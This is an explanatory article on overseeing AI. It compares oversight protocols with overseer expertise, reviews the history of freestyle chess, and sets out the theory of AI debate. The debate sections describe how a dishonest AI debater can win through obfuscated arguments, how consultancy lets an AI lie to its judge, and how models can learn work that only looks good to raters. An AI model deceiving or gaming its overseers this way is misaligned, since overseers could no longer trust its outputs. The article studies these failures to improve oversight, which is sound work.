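# Does the procedure matter more than the expert in overseeing AI?

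## What does it mean to compare a procedure with an expert?

AI oversight means judging whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. The overseer can be a person, such as a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis, or another AI, such as a smaller model that scores a larger one's answers. An organisation that wants better oversight can look for overseers with more expertise or give its current overseers a better procedure. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, popularised the claim that a good process can outweigh expertise. Whether that holds for AI oversight depends a good deal on who counts as an expert and which groups a study compares.

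### Why AI outputs need checking, and why checking gets harder

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two points at which developers need overseers. During training, developers reward a model for outputs that people rate highly, so the model can learn to produce work that merely looks good to raters. Once the model is in use, someone has to catch a false answer or a harmful action before it does damage.

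Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be harder to find. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh compares overseeing AI to supervising a fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. The work may also be outside the overseer's knowledge, or arrive faster than anyone can review it, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes of AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own. A second AI can keep up, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites findings that different models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable, which makes a second model's agreement weaker evidence that the work is correct. People who rely on AI may also lose the knowledge they need to oversee it, a dilemma that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats as central.

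Some outputs avoid these problems because there is an easy and reliable way to check them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. As Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof runs to millions of lines of code that people can barely read. But the code is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result a day later. Most work given to AI has no such checker. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that without one, telling a valid step from a merely plausible one takes about as much competence as doing the work, and often more.

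Researchers are developing methods for these harder cases, where overseers must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. This field, called scalable oversight, is young. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that the main proposals might not scale to superhuman systems.

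### Procedures and two kinds of expertise

An oversight protocol, or procedure, is a set of fixed rules for what overseers see, in what order and with what help, and for how to combine their judgments. In one simple protocol, each of three reviewers would write down an answer before seeing the AI's, read one argument for the AI's answer and one against it, and then give a probability that the AI's answer is correct. The organisation would average the three probabilities.

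In ad hoc oversight, "a worker must decide what to check and how," as Feigh puts it in Wilkins's *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), for example, describes workshops in which people who knew the subject were asked to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Most of them began by grading every test by hand and comparing their marks with the AI's, which is thorough but saves no work. It took them time to propose looking for the kinds of test the AI was likely to grade wrongly.

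Those graders had domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject the AI's output is about. Such expertise plainly helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, an error the supplied tests did not reveal. Self-rated beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, so the exact figures are uncertain.

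The graders at first lacked oversight skill, which is the ability to question and check an AI, and to judge rightly when to trust it, whatever the subject. Someone who knows no law uses this skill when they ask an AI the same legal question in two different ways and notice that the answers conflict. There is decent evidence that something like this is a separate ability. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI model. The people who did best alone were not always those who did best with the AI, and solo ability left at least 38% of the variation in the ability to work with AI unexplained. The participants were solving problems with an AI rather than auditing its work, so the ability measured is closely related to oversight skill but may not be the same.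 Practice alone does not seem to teach oversight skill, since experience with AI agents made no difference to how many defects people fixed in the programming study.

Procedure and expertise overlap more than their definitions suggest. An experienced programmer who always tests code with an empty list and a negative number is following a private procedure, but researchers will attribute the benefit to expertise because nobody prescribed those steps.

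### The four groups a fair test needs

A fair test needs novices and experts to check the same outputs, each group with and without the protocol. Testing only novices can show whether the protocol helps them, but not whether it helps experts. Comparing experts with novices while both work as they please doesn't measure the effect of a procedure. The figures below are invented and show the share of questions that each group judges correctly.

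| Invented example | Ad hoc | With protocol | Gain from protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Experts | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Gain from expertise | 15 points | 8 points | |

The average effect is (12 + 5) / 2 = 8.5 points for the protocol and (15 + 8) / 2 = 11.5 points for expertise. Expertise matters more here by 3 points, which is also the gap between novices with the protocol (72%) and experts without it (75%).

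That match is no accident of the numbers. Write N and E for the accuracy of novices and experts working ad hoc, and N′ and E′ for their accuracy with the protocol. Then:

- average effect of the protocol = [(N′ − N) + (E′ − E)] / 2
- average effect of expertise = [(E − N) + (E′ − N′)] / 2

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels N and E′, which have the same sign in both, and leaves (2N′ − 2E) / 2, or N′ − E. So in this design, procedure matters more than expertise exactly when novices with a procedure beat unaided experts. This assumes every group gets equal weight. A company whose overseers are nine-tenths novices would weight the novices' gain more heavily and put the protocol's value at 11.3 points.

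The other two groups are needed to show whether the protocol helps experts less than novices, and whether experts with the protocol do best of all. Studies seldom include all four groups, though. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should; 20 used novices and two used people with knowledge of the domain or of AI. Even when a study includes all four groups, researchers can randomly assign only the protocol, not expertise, and experts differ from novices in age, pay and motivation as well as in what they know.

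Any verdict also depends on which people and procedures are tested, because a study can only compare a particular change in procedure with a particular change in people. It can't measure the importance of procedure in general. If some protocol raised the beginner programmers' rate of fixing silent defects by 30 percentage points, from 16.7% to 46.7%, they would beat unaided intermediate programmers (39.1%) but lose to unaided advanced ones (57.1%). The researchers would conclude that procedure matters more than expertise if their experts were intermediate programmers, and less if they were advanced. The result would also depend on whether the procedure compared with, say, a medical degree was a one-page checklist or a month of training in a structured method.

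Comparing cost per point gained can give the opposite answer. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that a novice's check costs $5, the protocol adds another $5, and an expert's check costs $40. Giving novices the protocol adds 12 points at about 42 cents a point, while replacing ad hoc novices with ad hoc experts adds 15 points at about $2.33 a point. Expertise has the larger effect, but the protocol is the better value unless the last three points are worth the extra $30 a case, as they might be in surgery.

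### The AI's own answer as a fifth comparison

The fifth comparison is with accepting the AI's answer without checking it, which *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls full automation. If the AI is right more often than any of the four groups, their effort could be wasted. In the invented example, only experts with the protocol do better than an AI that is right 78% of the time, and no group does better than one that is right 85% of the time.

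In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions in law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking with an AI model, but the AI's own answers were right 75% of the time.

People with AI can do better than people alone without doing better than the AI alone. Doing better than both is called complementarity, or synergy by some researchers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, distinguishes this from improvement on the unaided person and points out that without it, one would do better to use whichever of the two is stronger. The same researchers' newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with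 AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so most published gains from working with AI leave open whether the human added anything.

### Measures of good oversight

Accuracy, the share of cases the overseer judges correctly, is the most common measure, but it can hide large differences in how often overseers catch errors. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers, some of them with help from an AI assistant. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, unaided people caught the error 36.7%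 of the time and assisted people 20.6%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because assisted people did better on the AI's correct answers.

Researchers measure two kinds of error separately. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Some studies define over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for the AI's wrong one. The choice of definition affects comparisons between novices and experts, because a novice who starts out wrong and accepts a wrong answer from the AI has over-relied only under the broader definition.

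The two error rates can also be used to work out when an overseer beats full automation. Let *a* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *o* the share of its wrong answers that the overseer accepts, and *u* the share of its right answers that the overseer rejects. On questions with two possible answers, the overseer's accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*). This exceeds *a* only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *au*, which means the overseer rejects more wrong answers than right ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, an overseer who catches half of its errors improves on it by rejecting fewer than 16.7% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 2.6%, so an overseer whose skill stays the same can go from useful to harmful as the AI improves.

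Researchers often score probability judgments with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better. Suppose an overseer gives each of ten AI answers an 80% chance of being right, and eight of them are. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25. (Some researchers sum the error over both possible answers, which doubles every figure.) Accuracy and the Brier score can rank protocols differently. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, against 69% for people who did not, a gap that chance could explain. Their Brier score was worse, 0.376 against 0.329.

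### Measuring whether a protocol rewards honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the judge (their word for the overseer) is the wrong measure of a protocol meant to train honest models. Their counterexample is a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the AI picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly pick the right answer, the judge would be very accurate without overseeing anything, and the protocol would not penalize a model that began to lie.

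The researchers propose measuring how much a model would gain by being truthful. They run the protocol twice on each question, with the AI arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other, and record the probability the judge assigns to the answer the AI argues for. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI says, scores zero because the two probabilities are the same.

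In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, with a weak AI model as the judge, debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers, did best of the protocols tested. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, did worse than giving the judge no argument at all. The dishonest AIs in this trial lied because the researchers told them to, and a model that deceives without being told to might do it better.

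The score difference can be used in the four-group comparison because the algebra holds for any score, but it could change the conclusion about whether the expert or the protocol matters more. An expert may add a lot of accuracy by already knowing the answers, while a protocol may add little accuracy but make lying much less rewarding. In a debate where equally able AIs present their arguments at the same time, the score difference amounts to a measure of the judge's performance, so accuracy is a fair guide to both how often the judge is right and how well the protocol discourages lying. In consultancy, accuracy and the score difference diverge.

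## Where did the idea that process beats expertise come from, and did it last?

Psychologists were comparing experts with fixed procedures long before AI oversight existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl collected twenty studies in which trained judges and a statistical formula predicted the same outcomes, such as academic results or parole violations. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer*, the formula won or tied in all but one. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude formulas, which give every factor the same weight, often beat experts. When William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. An oversight protocol differs from these formulas because it leaves the judgment with the overseer instead of replacing it.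 Meehl did see a use for people alongside the formula: someone who knows that a man has broken his leg should ignore a 90% prediction that he will go to the cinema on Friday. But *Don’t Touch the Computer* argues that in practice people see such exceptions everywhere and overrule good formulas too often.

### The 2005 freestyle tournament

Kasparov came to the question through chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a chess program during the games. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov (2010) wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

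In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any help, including programs, books, friends and grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess). According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the favourites, two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra, finished 16th and 24th in the 43-player main event. An unknown entrant called ZackS won the 48-player qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, both by a full point.

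ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster who also had computers and worked with another strong player, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) noted that some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points above them. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player who is *d* points weaker can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game. For a gap of 1,000 points that is about 0.003, or roughly one point in 300 games.

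Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone." He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to "a strong human + machine + inferior process."

### How the winners chose their moves

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Before a match they studied the opponent's past games in a database and prepared openings. During the game they listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience of similar positions or on agreement among several engines (programs that evaluate positions and suggest moves). They then divided up the candidates and explored different lines separately. When either found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of different engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz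 8. They knew what kinds of position each engine evaluated well or badly, and they tried to look past its horizon, the depth beyond which it stops searching and can miss a threat.

The deciding game of the final, after two draws, shows how much of this depended on preparation. Dobrov had found a good reply to their main opening, so they switched to a backup that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of engine games. Stephen had found their 16th move, a pawn advance, in a correspondence game. Opening books listed the position as fine for Dobrov because White usually retreated a bishop instead. At move 23, almost every engine's first choice was a quiet pawn move, but the team played a queen move because it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They eventually won.

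The method worked less well when time was short. In an earlier match, they learned who their opponent was only minutes beforehand and could not prepare. They nearly lost a game whose complications they didn't have time to work out.

### What one tournament can support

Cramton and Stephen were weak chess players, but they had experience with engines. When ChessBase asked ZackS about chess credentials halfway through the event, Stephen replied that the main one was having played over 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server. In AI oversight terms, the pair had modest domain expertise and a lot of oversight skill. Their win could just as well show that oversight skill beat domain expertise as that process beat expertise.

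The winning amateurs had also devised their own process, understood the reason for each step and could depart from it whenever they liked. That makes it closer to skilled ad hoc oversight than to a protocol for other people to follow. ChessBase found that most of the leading entrants didn't want to discuss their methods, so little is known about how the grandmasters used their engines. Kasparov seems to infer from the grandmasters' loss that their process was inferior. A proper test would have needed amateurs without the winners' method and grandmasters with it.

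Experts also did fairly well in 2005. The other three semi-finalists were all grandmasters, and the amateurs won the final with one win and three draws. But luck alone probably doesn't explain the amateurs' victory, given how far ahead they were in the two earlier stages. ChessBase reported that Cramton also reached the final of the eighth tournament in the series, in 2008.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence that skill with engines differs from skill at chess. It compares the same players' results in ordinary chess, in "centaur" chess, where a person and an engine play as a team, and in engine chess, where people only choose and tune the program. The data covered 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements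 human capabilities*. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their strength at ordinary chess. The negative relation might partly reflect who enters such events, since a weak player with no talent for engines has little reason to enter.

These results fit Riedl and Weidmann's finding that the people who do best alone are not always those who do best with an AI, but they don't isolate the effect of a procedure. Grandmasters may trust themselves too much. Behavioral Scientist reports that they interfere with the engine too often, while the best freestyle players overrule it only a handful of times a game. If so, a simple rule about when to overrule the engine might have given the grandmasters much of what they lacked.

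### Regan's comparison with engines alone

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to measure how much the human members of freestyle teams contributed, which wins over other teams do not show. He compared the quality of moves in freestyle games with that in games between engines. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate every reasonable move in each position. A statistical model then used these evaluations to convert the quality of the moves played into a rating. The freestyle games came from the finals of three tournaments in 2007 and 2008.

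| Players | Games | Rating from all moves (about 95% range) | Rating from first 60 moves (about 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finalists, 2007–08 | 129 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 84 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 90 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The teams led the engines of their own time by 121 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. But the engines' games tended to last much longer, and leaving out everything after move 60 cuts the lead to 56 points, or an expected score of 58%. By 2013, engines playing alone were within 16 points of the old teams on the same measure, well inside the margin of error.

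The engines and the freestyle teams in the 2007–08 comparison played under different conditions. Each engine ran on a single processor core, while a team could use several machines, so part of the teams' lead may have come from hardware. But the engines had more thinking time. The yardstick could also have favoured the teams, because many had used earlier versions of Rybka.

To avoid that last problem, Regan repeated an older and larger study with a different engine, Stockfish 4. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from all eight tournaments in the series with 849 by engines from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when Regan ranked performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked performances by the average size of their errors.

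The error measure is probably the better guide. Regan and colleagues found that human teams steer games towards positions with one clearly best move, which makes matching easier. By their estimate, a player rated 2500 would choose the engine's top move 54.5% of the time in positions from the freestyle finals, but 50.0% of the time in positions from engine games. So there is fairly good evidence that the best teams of 2007–08 improved on their engines, and little that the average entrant did. (Some freestyle entrants were engines playing alone, which blurs the comparison.)

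### When the human contribution became hard to detect

Engines playing alone were already winning parts of freestyle events in 2007. That June, a 32-processor machine won the main tournament of the sixth event, ahead of more than 100 other entrants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It came only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, a titled player, won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Finalists knew whom they would face, and human teams generally did better when they could prepare for particular opponents.

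In February 2010, the month of Kasparov's essay, the mathematician Timothy Chow objected that the 2005 result was out of date. Chow (2010) wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that the amount a human can add "keeps shrinking", and he expected future gains to come mainly from better engines.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who had helped to popularise freestyle chess, suggested in *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the turning point might be near. Some players on a computer-chess forum thought people no longer improved on the engine in ninety-minute games, but still did in correspondence chess, which allows about a day per move. Cowen listed ways a person could help, such as managing the engine's time or setting a trap in the opening, and expected most to get harder as engines improved. He thought the most durable was noticing where engines disagreed and having them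 look deeper.

The largest direct test came a few months later. Nickel (2014) directed a 30-player tournament and reported on it in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* after 18 of its 29 rounds. Human teams had played 96 games against engines playing alone, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, for a score of 55.7%. If each decisive game had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in ten. The teams also had White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 64.8% with White and 44.0% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54.4%. Against one private engine on powerful hardware, they only broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

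One game in the tournament shows why comparing engines is useful and how easily a person can fail to do it. Erdogan Günes was considering an attacking queen check, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw, so he traded pieces and settled for an equal endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, had seen another engine, Komodo, exploring the check and realised it was strong. Later tests confirmed that the check won. Stockfish needed about three minutes to find it, and Houdini took well over an hour.

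Regan and colleagues' preliminary analysis of the same tournament found no clear sign that human teams played better moves overall than engines alone. The teams could still have won slightly more games, because a well-prepared opening can beat a particular opponent without making the rest of the team's moves any better. Twenty of the teams' 24 wins against engines came with White, and Nickel attributes their advantage mainly to exploiting the opening.

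In 2017 an engine called Zor won a $20,000 freestyle tournament, and the best human team came third. The margin seems to have been small. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Steamhammer and Ozymandias posted an interim table with Zor half a point ahead of the leading human team after 12 games. They also warned that the records might sometimes be wrong about whether a person or an engine had been playing. Kasparov still maintained that year that a team with the right human operator could beat the best machine.

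In games of an hour or two, the human contribution became hard to detect around 2013 or 2014. The date is uncertain. Regan and colleagues point out that nobody held a freestyle event of comparable standard and prize money between 2008 and February 2014, so the advantage could have disappeared several years earlier without anyone measuring it. Comparing 2013 engines with 2008 teams also doesn't show what a 2013 team could have done. People had stopped helping well before then in very fast games, and they probably helped for longer in correspondence chess.

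The question is now hard to settle because so many games end in draws. In 2014, 72.5% of the games between human teams were drawn. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over a single move, almost every game is a draw. When both sides' engines play well enough to draw, a person's good ideas rarely change the result.

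## Why might a weak judge be able to check a much stronger AI?

Freestyle teams had to find better moves than their engines, and they could no longer do so once the engines were strong enough. An overseer only has to tell whether an answer is right, which can be much easier. Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. In computer science, P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and NP is the class for which it can check an answer in a reasonable time, given suitable evidence. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compared P to training AI on tasks that people can do themselves, and NP to training it on tasks that people can't do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip.

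Weak overseers cannot check much of a stronger AI's work unaided. A chess novice, for example, cannot tell whether a strong engine's move is the best one. The theoretical case for scalable oversight is that the right procedure lets a weak overseer check such work.

### Catching a stronger prover with questions

The idea goes back to interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A verifier with limited abilities questions a prover who may be far more capable and may be lying. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and the prover tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise he can only guess,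 and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

The verifier becomes almost certain of something she cannot see. Her procedure works because she keeps the coin toss secret and already knows the answer to the question she asks. Greater intelligence doesn't help a lying prover, because nothing he can observe depends on the coin.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this kind of questioning works for every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that is at most some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. But Shamir's method involves rewriting the problem as equations, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether a business plan is sound.

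### What optimal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues proposed replacing the random questions with an opponent. Two AIs each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known either fact, but each debater had a reason to bring up the one that helped its case. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

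The main theoretical result of "AI Safety via Debate" is that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters always make the best possible move. A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

The proof builds up from shorter exchanges. A judge working alone can decide the problems in P, and one who receives evidence from a single AI can decide those in NP. If a second AI may reply, the first wins if it can make a statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever the reply *y*, or ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where H is the judge's verdict on the question *q*. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. That includes perfect play in Go, if the number of turns is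 limited. An amateur can't tell who is winning from a position, but can find out by watching two perfect players finish the game and counting the score.

The judge in this theorem is an algorithm that never makes a mistake, and the designer may choose a different algorithm for each problem. In AI oversight, this corresponds to a judge who follows a protocol that leaves nothing to discretion. The theorem therefore supports the idea that procedure can replace the judge's knowledge, provided that someone who understands the problem has designed the procedure. It doesn't cover people who judge by their general impression. Irving and colleagues call the complexity theory an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments.

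They also ran a small experiment with AIs in every role. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

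*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later, stricter version that gives less support to the theory. When the judge did not learn, consultancy became less accurate as the arguing AI grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate barely beat simply combining the judge's verdicts over many random sets of pixels. The opponent seemed to help mainly by making the judge's quirks harder to exploit, which is useful but not the mechanism in the theorem.

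### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

Addition gives a simple example of the theoretical mechanism. Suppose a company has a list of 1,024 payments that add up to 50,310. Alice claims the total is 50,400, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can look up any payment but has no time to add them all.

Alice must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to her total. Because her total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Bob names a wrong subtotal, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat the process.

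| Payments in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50,400 | 50,310 |
| 512 | 25,300 | 25,210 |
| 256 | 12,610 | 12,520 |
| … | … | … |
| 2 | 190 | 100 |
| 1 | 137 | 47 |

After ten halvings only one payment is left. Alice says it was 137, the judge looks it up and finds 47, and Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions. Without Bob, a judge who compared ten random payments with Alice's copy of the list would have found a single false entry about 1% of the time. If Alice had been honest, all her subtotals would have been right, and Bob could only have led the judge to a payment that matched her figure. Either way, the judge reaches the right verdict without knowing anything about the company.

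The judge's work grows very slowly with the size of the problem. Narrowing a million payments down to one takes 20 halvings, and a billion takes 30. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ candidates, but a hundred halvings reduce the dispute to whether a single number is prime, which a computer can test quickly.

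Expertise would save the judge some time, because someone who can reliably add up 32 numbers can stop after five halvings. In this example, though, an expert and a novice reach the same verdict.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a debate a judge has to read. In its cross-examination method, Alice writes out her entire calculation and Bob points to one faulty step. In the payments dispute, she would write down every running total and he would point to the addition that went wrong. For a calculation with *s* elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits (binary digits): Bob's pointer, the result Alice claims for that step, and the step's two inputs.

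Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put it at around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, which is about the minimum when the answer depends on every bit. Some problems require more. If checking the debate in full would take a trillion steps, their formula gives 43 bits. Most of those bits are only used to locate what the judge must check, and the check itself is small.

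The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is still unclear whether debates between real language models are this efficient. The number of bits read is also an imperfect measure of human effort. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a closer measure, the number of times the debaters and the judge have to consult a person.

The payments example assumes that the claim splits cleanly into smaller claims, that an honest debater can find the flaw, and that the judge can settle the last step. Any of these assumptions can be wrong.

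### Claims that don't split cleanly

Subtotals add up exactly, so an error in the total must also appear in one of the parts. But a medical diagnosis may rest on several weak signs, and Irving and colleagues are unsure that focusing on one of them gives the right outcome. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that other truths may be knowable only through experience of many examples. In that case, there is no chain of steps to debate.

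Chance events cause a different problem. Suppose Alice presents a simulation of 100 coin tosses that all come up heads. Bob can't point to an impossible toss, because heads is an ordinary result each time, yet the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. He could win here by counting the heads, but Irving and colleagues don't believe that misleading simulations always contain such a clear sign.

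### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob finds the flaw in the payments example by adding up the numbers himself, but a judge may not always have such a method. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can then turn an easy question into an "obfuscated argument", one so hard to check that the honest debater can't locate the error, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments emerged naturally in the early experiments.

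Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and suppose Alice claims it is prime. A quick test shows Bob that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues that nothing between 2 and the number's square root divides it, and she splits this range in half. Bob knows that exactly one half contains a factor, but no published method would tell him which in a practical amount of time. If he guesses, he has to guess right about 1,000 times in a row. So Alice wins, although the claim splits cleanly and the judge could settle the last step with one division. (Bob could ask the judge to run the quick test instead, but most subjects offer no such shortcut.)

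Changing the judge's instructions doesn't solve the problem. If the number really were prime, an honest Alice could argue in the same way, and Bob would find no flaw because there was none. A judge who sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to find an error will reward obfuscation, and one who sides with Bob in those cases will reject true claims as well.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computing time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For example, an AI that had written a large program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

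Their newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoids this by changing Bob's task:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. He no longer has to choose one to attack.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

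With the 600-digit number, Bob can say there is a 50% chance that each half of the range is free of factors. To beat him, Alice has to say which of these figures is too low, and if she can't find the factors either, she does no better than chance. Bob wins when neither can find a flaw, so Alice no longer benefits from hiding one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can play this way without using much more computation than Alice.

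But Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by giving low probabilities to many subclaims. Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion changes little when those probabilities change slightly, a condition called stability. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but at 99% each, it drops to about 37%. An argument that a program works because it passes many overlapping tests is more stable, since doubt about any one test has little effect on the conclusion.

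The protocol rejects a true claim if every practical argument for it is unstable. Unstable arguments do not make the protocol easier to fool, however, because an honest Bob can still win on average against false arguments, stable or not. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

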